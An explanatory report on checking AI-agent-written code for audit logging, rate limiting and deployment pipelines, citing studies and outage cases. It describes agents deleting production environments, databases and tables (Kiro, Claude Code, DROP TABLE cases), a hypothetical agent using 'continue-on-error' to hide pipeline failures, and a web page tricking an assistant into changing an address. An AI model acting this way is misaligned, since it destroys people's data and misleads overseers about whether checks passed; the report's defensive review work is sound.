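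A company could easily choose too short a retention period. OWASP's *Application Logging Vocabulary Cheat Sheet* cites an annual survey in which companies take about 200 days on average to identify a breach. Two of MITRE's example commands for Azure storage set log retention to 90 days and 5 days. Either setting would delete the earliest records of a typical breach before the company identified it.

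The simplest way to protect logs from alteration is to use storage that doesn't allow edits. A hash chain is stronger. Each record contains a fingerprint of the one before it, so changing or deleting an old record breaks the chain. Ganesan proposes signed chains for agents' actions and sends the latest fingerprint to outside services, because someone could otherwise remove the newest records without breaking the chain. A chain can't reveal events that the code never logged.

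### How events go missing

An agent may wrap the audit call so that a storage fault can't interrupt users:

```python
def audit(event, user_id):
    try:
        event_store.save(event, user_id, time.time())
    except Exception:
        log.warning("could not store audit event")
```

With this version, password changes still succeed while the event store is down, which breaks A2. Removing the `try` block may not be enough. If the service saves the new password before it calls `audit`, the error arrives after the password has already changed. The service can avoid this by storing an event on each side of the change:

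```python
audit("password_change_requested", user.id)
save_password(user.id, new_hash)
audit("password_changed", user.id)
```

If the store rejects the first event, the function stops and the old password remains valid. If the function fails after recording that event, the log contains a request without a result, so an investigator knows to check that account.

Another approach is to save the change and its event in one database transaction, so that the database keeps both or neither, and have a separate job forward the event. myctrl.tools, which copies OWASP's 2025 advice, similarly recommends rolling back any transaction that throws an error. But with this approach, a password change can succeed while its event waits in the database, and a late event may be useless to the fraud detector, which looks for transfers within minutes of a password change. A short delay would probably be acceptable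 for profile changes, which are less urgent.

Code can also log an event that production systems don't record. In Python, an agent might write `logging.getLogger("audit").info("password_changed")`, but Python discards messages at this level unless somebody configures the logger. A test can still pass, because the test framework can attach a temporary destination and lower the threshold. Configuration settings can also prevent events from being recorded. One of MITRE's examples sets the audit level in a Microsoft framework to "None". Another turns on Azure storage logging with `--log d`, which records deletions but not reads or writes.

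Some log entries don't identify who acted. MITRE's corrected example for failed logins logs "Login attempt by user failed, trying again." The message contains no account name or address, so an investigator could count the attempts but not tell which account was under attack.

Events can also record the wrong party. Ganesan points out that services can't distinguish an agent's actions from its user's. If Ana lets an AI assistant manage her account and a malicious web page tricks it into changing her address, the event will list only Ana. Token exchange, a standard for swapping one access token for another, has separate fields for the person (the subject) and whoever is acting for them (the actor). The account service can copy both into its events, as `"user": "ana", "actor": "assistant-17"`. This works only if the assistant has its own credential, because the service can't distinguish it from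 Ana if it logs in with her password.

Finally, the events may stop without anyone noticing. OWASP's *V16*, the logging chapter of ASVS 5.0, treats alerting as probably a separate system and leaves it out of scope, so a service can meet the chapter's requirements while nobody watches its events. OWASP's 2025 list of the ten main application risks covers both logging and alerting in one category, "Logging & Alerting Failures", according to MITRE's *OWASP Top Ten 2025 Category A09:2025*.

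A heartbeat is a simple alarm for this. Each of the eight copies sends a test event every minute, and a separate system alerts the on-call engineer if any copy sends nothing for five minutes. Ganesan's design, which he has not fully built, uses a signed heartbeat to expose interruptions in the same way. A heartbeat shows that events can reach storage, but it would continue normally if a later edit removed the audit call from the password-change code. The company can catch that with a nightly job that compares password changes in the database with the events in storage.

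### Reconciling triggered events with stored ones

Outsiders find logging hard to test. OWASP's *A09:2021* (2021) notes that testers often rely on interviews, or ask after a simulated attack whether anyone detected it. A company can test its own service's logging better because it can read the stored logs.

The engineer starts by listing the actions that should create events, using the requirements, the routes and the code that changes the database rather than a search for `audit` calls. The engineer then triggers every action once through every route and looks for each event in the storage that the fraud detector reads. The results might look like this:

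| Action | Website | Mobile app | Administrator's script |
|---|---|---|---|
| Login | Stored | Stored | – |
| Failed login | Stored | Stored | – |
| Password change | Stored | Stored | Missing |
| Profile change | Stored | Missing | Stored |
| Refused profile change | Missing | Missing | – |
| Account closure | Stored | Stored | Stored |

Four of the 15 combinations create no event. The agent adds the missing calls, and the engineer repeats the whole round until all 15 events arrive with the right fields.

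Measuring whether events get lost on the way to storage is worthwhile only after that. The engineer triggers each combination 20 times, for 300 actions in total, spread across all eight copies of the service. Each action has its own request number, and the engineer compares the numbers sent with the numbers stored instead of comparing totals. If the service lost three events and stored three others twice, the total would still be 300.

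Suppose all 300 arrive. The loss rate could still be above zero, because a small random loss might not show up in 300 attempts. If each event has the same independent chance *p* of getting lost, the probability that all *n* arrive is:

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> ≈ e<sup>−*pn*</sup>

The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this probability falls to 5%. Since e<sup>−3</sup> is about 0.05, *pn* has to be about 3, which gives an upper bound of 3/*n*. For 300 events, the bound is 1%. If the service lost 1% of its events, the test would have had about a 5% chance of finding no losses.

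Whether 1% is good enough depends on the volume of events. A service that creates 20,000 events a day could be losing up to 200 of them. To lower the bound to 0.1%, the engineer would need about 3,000 events with no losses. If one of the 300 had gone missing, the bound would rise to about 1.6%, but finding out what happened to that event would be more useful than recalculating the bound.

The calculation doesn't cover event types that the code never emits. If nobody listed changes of email address and the service doesn't record them, it loses 100% of those events however many logins arrive, so the engineer has to establish which types exist before measuring losses. The 1% bound also applies only to the combinations together and assumes that they all use the same path to storage. For any one combination, 20 arrivals out of 20 give an upper bound of about 14% on the loss rate.

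Real losses are often not random. A copy that crashes may lose its whole queue of unsent events, and a test run while nothing is failing won't show that. The engineer should repeat the run while restarting a copy and while the event store is down for a minute, and report those results separately. It's also worth running a removal test on one audit call to check that the comparison reports the missing event.

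### Forged lines and secrets

A log can also contain things that shouldn't be there. Suppose the service records failed logins with this line:

```python
log.write(f"{now} login_failed user={name}\n")
```

An attacker can submit a username that contains a line break followed by text in the log's own format. The log then contains two lines:

```
2026-10-07T09:14:58Z login_failed user=ana
2026-10-07T09:14:59Z login_ok user=ben
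```

Ben never logged in, and the attacker typed the whole second line. This is log injection, and language models are very bad at preventing it. In *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026) gave 119 small coding tasks to 32 models from seven families, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.7 Flash, and had each model write 100 programs per task. The prompts did not mention security. The researchers ran a functional test and an attack on every program. Among the programs that worked, the share vulnerable to log injection stayed near the maximum in every family, regardless of model size or version. The Python programs that the researchers inspected wrote the message into the log unchanged, much as in the line above.

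Santos de Moura and colleagues did not test Claude, but they report that an earlier study using the same benchmark found the same weakness in GPT, Claude Sonnet and Llama models. The benchmark tests several weaknesses with only one or two tasks each, so the result may partly reflect how those tasks are worded. Each task also involved writing a single function in isolation. An agent working in a repository with a safe logging library might do better, and so might a model told to prevent forged entries. The researchers advise manually reviewing any generated code that writes logs, whichever model produced it.

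To prevent forged entries, OWASP's *CRV2 LoggingCode*, an archived guide for code reviewers, recommends cleaning line breaks and other separators out of event data. If the service builds each event with a JSON library, the library turns a line break into the two characters `\n`, which keeps the event on one line. The engineer can confirm this by trying to log in with a username that contains a line break and counting the new entries. The reconciliation should run in both directions, because a forged entry would appear as a stored event that no action triggered. Even with JSON, a username could contain a script that runs when someone opens the log in a browser, so OWASP's *Implement Security Logging and Monitoring* recommends making sure that untrusted data can't execute in the log viewer.

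Secrets are the other kind of unsafe content. ASVS 5.0 says an application may have to keep passwords and payment details out of its logs, and should record session tokens only in hashed or masked form. With a hashed token, an investigator can link the events of one session, but a thief who reads the log can't use the token. Failed logins need particular care because people sometimes type their password into the username box. The service can avoid storing the password by recording the account number when what they typed matches an account, and "unknown account" otherwise. The company then loses the list of names an attacker tried, which might have helped an investigation.

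There is less evidence on how often agents write secrets to logs. Vanta's small search for personal data in them found none.

### What studies of agents' logging have counted

*Do AI Coding Agents Log Like Humans?* examined 4,550 pull requests by agents. In 45 of the 77 repositories, agents changed logging in a smaller share of their pull requests than people did. However, the researchers counted log statements by searching for calls such as `logger.info(` and `console.log(`. That search would find a log message that an update took 41 ms but miss an audit call such as `audit("password_changed", user.id)`, so the results mostly describe diagnostic logging.

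People used INFO-level messages more than agents did in about a quarter of the repositories. Based on a manual inspection, the researchers suggest that part of the gap came from confirmations such as "operation completed", which people wrote more often. A record of a successful password change is a similar kind of message, so this finding may still be relevant to audit events.

The study also reports that agents failed to follow 67% of logging requests, but this figure comes from only 15 pull requests whose linked issues asked for logging, five of which complied. Another 36 pull requests came from repositories whose instruction files asked for logging, and three complied. Some agents may never have received those files, and a general rule such as "log all errors" may not have applied to every change. The samples are too small and the results too uncertain to predict how an agent would respond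 to A1.

Reviewers commented on logging in only about 2% of pull requests, whether an agent or a person had written the code. People made 72.5% of the later changes to logging in the agents' pull requests, usually without asking for a correction first. Since neither instructions nor review comments seemed reliable, the researchers recommend automated checks that block code without the required logging. For the account service, such a check could fail the build if a route changes data without calling `audit`. It would catch a missing call, but not an event that gets lost before it reaches storage.

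## Accepting rate limiting

The account service needs more than one rate limit, because different attacks produce different patterns of requests.

| Harm | Example | What to count |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | Trying thousands of reset codes for one user | Attempts per account |
| Bulk copying | Submitting a million email addresses to the registration page to learn who is a customer | Requests per client |
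| Cost | Requesting reset emails that the company pays for | Emails per account, and in total |
| Loss of service | Flooding the login page, where every attempt runs a deliberately slow password hash | Requests per client, and in total |

The company's requirement list covers only login attempts (R1 and R2), so an agent could meet both requirements and leave everything else in the table unprotected.

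Agents also lack the information to choose a limit. Help Net Security's *The AI code vulnerabilities that grow with your app* (2026) reports on 28 applications that the security company Theori built with coding agents. Resource exhaustion, which includes missing rate limits, was the most common flaw, at 21% of findings. Theori's technical chief, Andrew Wesie, explains that setting a limit requires knowing how many requests the service should handle, and that this number often isn't in the code. Someone at the company then has to supply it.

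### How a token bucket works

Many limiters use the token bucket algorithm, in which tokens are a count, unrelated to login tokens. Each client or account has a bucket with a capacity (the most tokens it can hold) and a refill rate.

1. Give a new client a full bucket.
2. When a request arrives, multiply the time since the previous request by the refill rate and add that many tokens. Discard any above the capacity.
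3. If the bucket holds at least one token, remove one and let the request through. Otherwise refuse the request, normally with HTTP status 429.
4. Save the number of tokens and the time.

Suppose the capacity is five and the bucket gains five tokens a minute, or one every 12 seconds. If a client sends six requests at once, five get through. Twelve seconds later the client can send one more. After a minute without requests the bucket is full again, and it stays at five however long the client waits. In any period of length *t*, a bucket with capacity *C* and refill rate *r* lets through at most *C* + *rt* requests.

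That formula shows that a token bucket can exceed the limit in R1, which allows five login attempts in 15 minutes. If an agent sets the capacity to five and adds a token every three minutes, an attacker could make five attempts at once and four more at three-minute intervals, for a total of nine in under 15 minutes. A test that sends six requests in a row would still pass. To meet R1 exactly, the limiter can store the times of the last five attempts it allowed and refuse a new one while the oldest is less than 15 minutes old.

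Steps 2 to 4 also have to run as one indivisible operation. Otherwise, two copies of the service can read the last token at the same moment and both let their request through. An attacker can exploit this by sending hundreds of guesses at once.

### Guessing a six-digit code

Suppose a user who forgets their password receives an email with a six-digit code that is valid for ten minutes. Anyone who enters the code can set a new password, log in and make payments. There are a million possible codes, so an attacker who makes *N* different guesses has an *N* in a million chance of entering the right one.

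| Limit on guesses | Guesses in ten minutes | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| None, at 1,000 a second | 600,000 | 60% |
| Five a minute, one shared count | 50 | 0.005% |
| Five a minute, eight separate counts | Up to 400 | Up to 0.04% |

A token bucket that starts full adds five guesses to the second row and up to 40 to the third, which hardly changes the result.

The attacker can request a new code when the old one expires, so the small risk from separate counts adds up over the 144 ten-minute periods in a day. The chance of getting into a particular account is about 0.7% a day with one shared count and nearly 6% with eight separate counts.

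The company can lower both figures by cancelling a code after five wrong guesses and sending at most three codes an hour. An attacker then gets 360 guesses a day, with about a 0.04% chance that one is right. But the attacker can use up the three codes and prevent the real user from resetting their password. An attacker who doesn't care which account they get into can spread guesses over thousands of users, so the company also needs a limit per client.

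Reset codes are not login attempts, so R1 doesn't cover them. The company adds two rows to its list. R3 allows five guesses a minute per account, counted across all eight copies, and R4 allows three reset emails an hour per account.

### No limit, or one that nothing calls

The counts by Farinha and IOActive suggest that models rarely add a limiter unasked. In *Extracting Recurring Vulnerabilities from Black-Box LLM-Generated Software*, Kordonsky, Levi and colleagues (2026) give a better idea of which features lack one. They had six models write 1,050 web applications and scanned the code with CodeQL and Semgrep. For each model, they made a table linking features a visitor can see, such as a search box, to the flaws that recurred in the code behind them.

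CodeQL's rule for missing rate limits appears in all six tables except Gemini 3 Pro's. In the table for Claude 4.5 Opus, it appears beside 15 of 22 features, including registration, password reset and the administrators' panel. It doesn't appear beside password login, but that is not evidence that Claude rate-limited logins. The researchers ranked a flaw lower if they had already listed it for other features, so a common flaw could be missing from a feature's row.

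An attacker who knows which model wrote a site could use that model's table to decide what to try first. On held-out applications, the tables predicted at least one of CodeQL's findings 69.4% of the time, compared with about 10% for the same number of randomly chosen rules. The researchers attribute this to stable patterns in each model's code, noting that flaws recurred more often across different types of application than within one type. That comparison is somewhat lopsided, because a flaw in an online shop could recur in any of four other types of application. The findings also come from scanners, although the researchers checked a sample of CodeQL's findings by hand and judged 82% to be genuine.

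Kordonsky and colleagues ran a matchmaking site written by Grok and sent it a rapid series of login requests for one email address. The site never returned a 429 or slowed the requests down, though the paper doesn't say how many were sent. In another test of the same site, its database wasn't running. If that was also true of the login test, the server may have failed before it could check any password, and a limiter that counts only wrong passwords would not have been triggered. The test is good evidence that nothing limited requests before they reached the login code, but it doesn't show that an attacker could have guessed a password.

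Security companies have published similar results from smaller tests. None of the models in Bugcrowd's *hacking vibe coded apps* added rate limiting on its own. Infinum's *Security Gaps in Vibe-Coded Applications* lists missing rate limits among the flaws found in three applications written by Gemini Pro. The prompts for these applications ranged from giving no security guidance to explicitly requiring compliance with an OWASP testing guide.

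Sometimes the code defines a rate limiter but never uses it. *the missing rate limit on password reset*, a lesson from a web-development course, gives a typical example. `rate-limit.ts` contains a fully configured `resetLimiter`, but the password-reset route never imports it, so twenty identical requests all succeed.

The evidence that agents do this regularly comes mainly from DryRun's test, and accounts of that test differ. Help Net Security reports that no agent connected the limiter it had defined. DryRun Security (2026) partly confirms this in its announcement, which lists a "lack of application-level brute force protections" among four weaknesses found in every final codebase. The announcement also describes agents that built a security mechanism but didn't apply it everywhere, though its example is the WebSocket login check and it doesn't mention disconnected limiters. Grith's *87%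 of AI-Generated Pull Requests Ship Security Vulnerabilities*, a blog post by another vendor, is hard to reconcile with either account because it reports that login routes had rate limits and password-reset routes did not.

Only one news article therefore supports the claim that all the codebases had disconnected limiters. DryRun's results also call for some caution because the company sells the scanner that produced them. The test covered only six codebases, built by models that newer ones have since replaced, and the prompts gave no security guidance. Still, in all three accounts, agents left sensitive routes without a working limit, so a reviewer who finds a limiter in the code should check that it works on each route that needs it.

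### Limits that an attacker can avoid

Some limiters run on every request and still fail to stop an attacker. Separate counts in the eight copies are one cause. Another is a client identity that the caller can forge:

```python
client = request.headers["X-Forwarded-For"]
if not bucket_for(client).allow():
    return refuse(429)
```

When requests pass through a gateway, the service sees the gateway's network address instead of the user's, so gateways put the user's address in the `X-Forwarded-For` header. But callers can send that header too. If the gateway passes on what they wrote, an attacker who invents a new address for each request gets a new, full request allowance every time. The rate limiter should use only the address that the company's own gateway added.

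Ignoring the header altogether causes the opposite problem. All users then share the gateway's bucket, and the limiter starts refusing requests from honest users. The company would at least hear about this problem quickly.

Account names can cause a similar problem. If the login code treats `Ana` and `ana` as the same user but the limiter doesn't, the attacker gets a separate attempt limit for each spelling.

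A limit can also cover the obvious route and miss another way in. Password reset is the usual example, since a limit on logins achieves little if anyone can guess reset codes freely. With WebSockets, the service has to count each message, because middleware that runs once per web request counts only the request that opens the connection, and that connection can then carry thousands of guesses.

Finally, the limiter may fail open when its shared store is down. In the reset-code example, that raises the attacker's chance from 0.005% to 60% during the outage. The attacker may be able to cause the outage, for example by sending requests under millions of invented names until the store runs out of memory for their buckets. With the fallback in R2, each copy keeps its own count, and the chance stays at or below about 0.04%. R2 was written for logins, so the company should extend it to R3.

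### Limits at the gateway

The company's gateway can count requests to all eight copies together and apply one limit. The application can then go without its own limiter, provided someone has confirmed that the gateway's limit exists.

Xygeni's *Rate-Limit Absence*, the documentation for a scanner rule, gives missing rate limiters a low severity because a code scanner can't detect limits set at the gateway. The rule may also miss some real omissions. It looks for signs of a rate-limiting library in the route's file and the application's start-up files, so an application that loads a limiter but never attaches it would probably pass. The rule also checks only endpoints that require authentication, which may exclude the login and password-reset pages.

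To confirm the limit, the reviewer finds out who runs the gateway and reads the live production setting. The reviewer then sends requests above the limit to the public address of a test environment with the same setting. The reviewer also tries to reach one copy of the service directly. If that works from the open internet, an attacker can bypass the gateway. The requirement list should record where the limit is, who maintains it and when somebody last tested it. Otherwise, the gateway's owner could remove the limit without knowing that the account service relies on it.

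A gateway limit may not be enough for R1 and R3, which count attempts per account. Gateways can easily count requests per address, but the account name is usually in a part of the request that many gateways don't inspect. If the gateway allows each address five guesses a minute, an attacker with 1,000 addresses could make 50,000 guesses at one reset code in ten minutes, for a 5% chance of success. The company could use the gateway to protect against floods and bulk copying, and keep the per-account limits in the application.

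### Exceeding the limit on purpose

An engineer can find most of these faults by exceeding the running service's limits in several ways. When Amplifying tested code written by Claude and Codex, two static scanners found no issues, and the bugs appeared only when the application was running.

The test environment needs eight copies of the service and the same gateway settings as production. For R3, the engineer submits wrong reset codes for one account and lets the bucket refill between runs.

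| Run | Expected result | Likely fault otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Six guesses from one client | The service checks five and refuses the sixth | No limiter, a disconnected one or separate counts |
| One guess from each of six clients | The service checks five and refuses the sixth | The limiter counts only by address |
| One guess sent directly to each of the eight copies | The copies check five and refuse three | Each copy counts alone |

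The third run is needed because some gateways send all of a client's requests to the same copy, so the first run would pass even if every copy kept its own count. If the gateway is supposed to enforce the limit, the engineer skips the third run and checks that the copies refuse direct connections.

All the guesses in a run have to arrive within 12 seconds, because after that the bucket gains a token and the service correctly allows a sixth guess. After a refusal, the engineer immediately submits the right code, which the service should also refuse. If it accepts the code, the limiter may be running after the code check, and an attacker could keep guessing despite the refusals. The right code should work once the bucket has a token again.

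To test the per-client limit, the engineer sends requests for many different accounts from one address, each with a different made-up `X-Forwarded-For` value. The service should refuse the requests once they exceed that client's limit. The engineer then repeats the first run of the R3 test on every other route that accepts a reset code, including the mobile app's, and over a single WebSocket connection if the service supports WebSockets.

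## Accepting deployment automation

A deployment pipeline turns a code change into a running service. On GitHub, the instructions for it are in files called workflows. An event such as a merge starts a workflow, a machine called a runner carries out the steps, and GitHub collects the logs and results, as Datadog Security Labs explains. For the account service, a complete pipeline could work like this:

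1. A developer or an agent proposes a change, and the pipeline runs the tests and security scans on it.
2. After the merge, the pipeline builds a package and installs it in a test environment.
3. A second person approves the release.
4. The pipeline installs the same package in production and sends it 5% of the traffic.
5. Health checks watch the new version for ten minutes.
6. If the new version is healthy, the pipeline sends it the rest of the traffic. Otherwise the old version takes all the traffic again.

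An agent asked to "deploy the service whenever somebody merges" only needs to build the package and install it in production. Users get the new feature whether or not the pipeline includes other controls, and leaving them out makes it faster. In IOActive's tests, nearly two-thirds of generated pipelines failed, though some failed because of added flaws rather than missing controls.

### A checklist for a pipeline

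The company's requirement list has two rows on deployment, covering approval (D1) and production credentials (D2), while a fuller list has nine controls. An engineer can run the checks below in a copy of the pipeline that deploys to a test environment.

| Control | Typical omission | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Tests and scans that can block | A scan that only writes a report | Submit a change with a failing test |
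| Approval for production | A release job that starts by itself | Try to approve a release from the account that wrote it |
| Separate environments | One credential that works in both test and production | Try to reach the production database from a test job |
| Narrowly scoped tokens | Write access for every job | Try to push a commit from the test job |
| Pinned dependencies | `uses: some/action@v4`, or no lock file | Search for anything named by a tag or a version range |
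| Staged rollout | A release to all copies at once | Count the requests that each version receives |
| Health checks | A check that always returns "ok" | Release a version that can't reach its database |
| Tested rollback | A rollback script that nobody has run | Roll back after the new version has written data |
| Tested backups | A backup that nobody has restored | Restore the latest one to an empty database and log in |

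Some of these controls depend on settings outside the files that the agent writes. Suppose its workflow contains this job:

```yaml
deploy:
  environment: production
  steps:
    - run: ./release.sh
```

In GitHub, an environment is a deployment target with its own rules and secrets. The environment's settings determine whether someone has to approve this job. If nobody has set up an environment called `production`, GitHub creates one without any rules and runs the job immediately. A reviewer who reads only the file may wrongly think it meets D1.

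Houwing (2025), in *GitHub Actions learnings from the recent nx hack*, recommends storing critical secrets in the environment because every workflow in a repository can use repository-level secrets. The company can then require a reviewer's approval before any job receives the production credential, which helps with both D1 and D2. If an agent later drops the `environment` line, the omission is easy to notice because the job gets no credential and the deployment fails instead of going ahead without approval.

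GitHub also gives each workflow a token for working with the repository. According to Houwing, these tokens originally had write access by default. GitHub later changed the default to read-only but left existing accounts as they were, so the same workflow file can run with different permissions in two repositories. He advises denying all permissions at the top of the file and granting each job only what it needs:

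```yaml
permissions: {}
jobs:
  test:
    permissions:
      contents: read
```

He would also turn off the setting that lets GitHub Actions create and approve pull requests. That matters for D1, which forbids an agent from approving a release.

Pinning applies to the ready-made actions that a workflow uses as well as to the service's own packages. Whoever controls an action can move a tag such as `v4` to different code, but a commit hash always identifies the same code. A pinned action doesn't receive security improvements, so pins have to be updated regularly. In June 2026, GitHub (2026) released version 7 of its checkout action, which fetches code for a workflow. This version blocks common forms of an attack that uses the `pull_request_target` trigger. Workflows with this trigger run with the repository's own token and secrets. If such a workflow fetches and runs a stranger's unreviewed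 code, that code typically gets the same privileges. A pipeline pinned to an older version may lack this protection.

Houwing wrote his recommendations after attackers compromised Nx, a software build tool, in August 2025. He thought AI had generated the vulnerable workflow. *S1ngularity*, the maintainers' account by Strumpflohner, doesn't confirm this, so the attack can't be counted as a failure of AI-written code.

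### How a pipeline reports success without checking

Every command returns a number, called its exit status, when it finishes. Zero means success. A pipeline normally uses this number to decide whether a step passed, without interpreting what the command printed. Suppose the agent writes this `release.sh`:

```bash
pytest
scan-code . | tee scan.log
check-dependencies || true
deploy production
curl https://accounts.example.com/health
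echo "Release succeeded"
```

This script can print "Release succeeded" after every test has failed and the scanner has found a hardcoded password.

| Step | Why a failure doesn't stop the release |
|---|---|
| Tests | By default, Bash runs the next line whatever the exit status was. |
| Code scan | The scan's output goes to `tee`, which saves a copy. Bash uses the exit status of the last command in a pipe, so it sees that `tee` succeeded. |
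| Dependency check | If the check fails, Bash runs `true`, which always succeeds. |
| Deployment | Bash continues, and the old version may answer the health check. |
| Health check | By default, `curl` treats an error page as a successful response. |
| Final message | `echo` succeeds, and its exit status becomes the status of the whole script. |

Workflow files can hide failures too. On GitHub, `continue-on-error: true` lets a job pass after one of its steps fails. A team might reasonably use it while trying out a scanner that raises many false alarms, but an agent told to "fix the pipeline" could use it to hide a real failure. A job that GitHub skips because of a condition also counts as successful, even if the repository requires that job before a merge. Some scanners exit with code zero, which signals success, even when they find problems, unless an option changes this.

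A stricter version of the script looks like this:

```bash
set -euo pipefail
pytest
scan-code . | tee scan.log
check-dependencies
deploy production
curl --fail https://accounts.example.com/ready
echo "Release succeeded"
```

In the first line, `-e` makes Bash stop when a command fails, `-u` makes an undefined variable an error, and `pipefail` makes a pipeline fail if any command in it fails. The `|| true` had to be removed because `-e` ignores failures in a command followed by `||`. With `--fail`, `curl` returns an error when the server returns one. The script still deploys before it checks the service's health, so if that check fails, the faulty version stays in production until someone rolls it back.

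The reviewer can test the pipeline by submitting changes it should reject. One run contains a failing test, another a made-up password that the scanner should detect, and a third a package with a known vulnerability. Each fault needs its own run because the first failure stops the script before it reaches the later checks. After each run, the reviewer checks which version is running in the target environment, because the pipeline may deploy the change even when it reports a failure.

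The health check needs its own review. An agent might write this one:

```python
@app.get("/health")
def health():
    return "ok"
```

An "ok" response shows only that the program can answer a web request. The program would still return "ok" if the database were down or the event store were rejecting every audit event. The `/ready` check in the stricter script could log in with a test account, verify the token and store a test event.

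The company should also keep the simple check and use it to decide when to restart a copy of the service. If it used `/ready` for that and the event store went down, all eight copies would fail the check at once. Restarting them would interrupt logins without repairing the event store.

### What a staged rollout limits

Suppose the account service receives two million requests an hour. The number of requests that reach a faulty version is the hourly traffic multiplied by the share sent to that version and by the number of hours until someone or something stops it.

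| Release | Share of traffic | Time until caught | Requests affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged | 5% | 10 minutes | About 16,700 |
| To everyone | 100% | 40 minutes | About 1.33 million |

The staged release affects one-eightieth as many requests because the new version receives one-twentieth as much traffic and the fault is caught in a quarter of the time.

Replacing one of the eight copies would not produce these figures. If the gateway shared requests equally, that copy would get 12.5% of the traffic, and about 41,700 requests would reach the fault in ten minutes. The gateway must be able to send a chosen share of traffic to the new version, and it should assign each user to a version rather than each request. If it picks 5% of requests at random, a user who sends 20 requests has a 64% chance of reaching the faulty version at least once.

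Ten minutes may not be long enough to detect a rare fault. If the new version fails on one request in 10,000, the 16,700 requests would produce fewer than two errors on average, with about a 19% chance of producing none.

A missing security check might produce no errors at any level of traffic. If a release removed the ownership check from `update_profile`, the new version would look as healthy as the old one. To catch this, the pipeline can send the new version requests it must refuse, such as one test user's attempt to edit another's profile, or a request with an expired token. If the new version accepts any of them, the pipeline stops the rollout.

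Rollback can also fail if the new version has changed the database in a way that the old version can't read. To test for this, an engineer creates an account with the new version, rolls back and tries to log in to that account. A rollback can remove a control without raising any error. For example, if the company rolls back the first release with token expiry (C6), the old version will accept expired tokens again. The pipeline should therefore send the same forbidden requests after a rollback.

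Rolling back the code doesn't restore deleted data, so the company needs backups too. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) describes how the engineer Alexey Grigorev lost a production database with years of course data while using Claude Code. A set-up mistake on a new laptop led the automation to treat the production system as something it could delete. Grigorev eventually recovered the data with help from AWS, Amazon's cloud business. He later wrote that letting the agent both make and carry out the changes had removed safety checks that should have prevented the deletion.

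The engineer testing a backup should restore it, confirm that recent accounts are present and record how long the restore took. The credential that deploys the service shouldn't be able to delete the backups. It's also worth checking what happens when someone deletes the database, since one module in the SOC 2 study skipped the final backup outside production.

### Two disputed cases at Amazon

News reports have linked Amazon outages to its use of AI tools, but Amazon disputes important parts of those reports. In February 2026, the Financial Times reported on an AWS outage from the previous December. According to The Decoder's summary of the report, which relied on four people familiar with the matter, engineers had allowed Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, to make certain changes, and the agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment". This interrupted a customer-facing system for 13 hours.

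The Verge's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent’s mistake* adds that Kiro normally needs two people to sign off before it can push changes. In this case, Kiro had its operator's permissions, which were broader than expected because of a human error.

Amazon attributes the outage to "user error", specifically a misconfigured role, and says it could have happened with any developer tool or a manual action. It says the outage briefly interrupted one service, AWS Cost Explorer, in one of its 39 geographic regions. It also denies the newspaper's claim that a second event affected AWS. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* notes that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted the environment.

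The two accounts of the cause are compatible. A person could have misconfigured the role, and the agent could then have used the extra access to delete the environment. Amazon later introduced several safeguards, including mandatory peer review for production access. If The Verge's description is right, the two-person sign-off was an incomplete control because the operator's permissions could be used to bypass it.

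The case supports giving agents narrow permissions and testing whether they can bypass an approval step. It isn't evidence that agents omit controls from the code they write, because the reported damage came from an action the agent took, and neither account attributes the misconfigured role to an agent.

The second dispute concerns a meeting of Amazon's retail engineers in March 2026. Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) quotes a briefing note, seen by the Financial Times, that described a "trend of incidents" in recent months with a "high blast radius", meaning each fault affected a large part of the system. The note listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. According to Nolan, CNBC reported that someone deleted the reference to AI before the meeting. Fortune (2026), also citing CNBC, reports that a senior vice-president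 planned to add "controlled friction" to deployments affecting the most critical parts of the shopping site.

Amazon responded that none of the incidents involved AI-written code and only one involved AI tools. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon calls the cause "unrelated to AI" and says its systems let the engineer's error have a broader impact than it should have. "Unrelated" seems too strong, since the engineer acted on an AI tool's bad advice. Amazon also denies introducing new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools, contrary to the Ars Technica headline.

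The note and Amazon's denial may both be accurate. A change based on an AI tool's advice is AI-assisted even if a person writes every line. The note and the denial may also cover different periods, because the note described a trend over several months, while the denial covers outages within about a week.

Amazon's account suggests that some limit on the spread of an error, such as a staged rollout, was missing or inadequate. Amazon doesn't say which limit failed or who built it, so the case doesn't show that a coding agent left anything out.

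### What outage surveys measure

Surveys mostly record opinions, so they are not clearly a better guide than two disputed cases. Stokel-Walker (2026), *AI code causes real world production outages*, reports that 81% of engineering leaders said their organisation had experienced a production incident or outage linked to AI coding tools in the previous six months. The figure comes from a report by Undo, which sells debugging tools and surveyed 300 senior leaders at large US and UK companies in July and August 2026.

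The 81% can't be used as the probability that AI-written code will cause an outage. "Linked to" could refer to anything from a missing control to bad advice, and the article doesn't describe any independent check of the incidents or give a comparable figure for code written without AI. Large companies also have outages without AI coding tools. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* mentions a 15-hour AWS outage in October 2025 that Amazon blamed on a bug in its automation software.

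TechTarget cites a survey of 1,100 developers by SonarSource, which sells a code scanner. In it, 96% said they did not trust AI-generated code to be functionally correct, but only 48% said they always checked it before committing it. The survey did not measure outages.

### Agents that could delete production tables

*The Vulnerability With No CVE* (Salomon, Shaked and Noga, August 2026) describes three developers on one team who had turned off their coding agents' approval prompts because the interruptions slowed them down. Their development environments also contained credentials that could reach production database infrastructure.

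During legitimate debugging, two of the agents ran `DROP TABLE`, which deletes a database table, on production systems. Both tables were temporary, and the developers had recently created them and meant to rebuild them. The commands matched the intended work, and no production data was lost. But no control checked whether a table was temporary or important before the command ran.

The agents did nothing wrong here, and the missing control was in their environment. Production access and the lack of approval prompts might each have been acceptable alone. An agent limited to a test database can't delete production data even without approval prompts, and production access is less dangerous if someone has to approve each destructive command. A reviewer who checks these settings separately could miss the risk of combining them.

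Salomon and colleagues reconstructed the events from agent settings, session records and database logs, but those records are confidential. They don't present the case as an estimate of how common such access is. They work for Bluebear Security and use the case to argue for a new way of recording this kind of risk.

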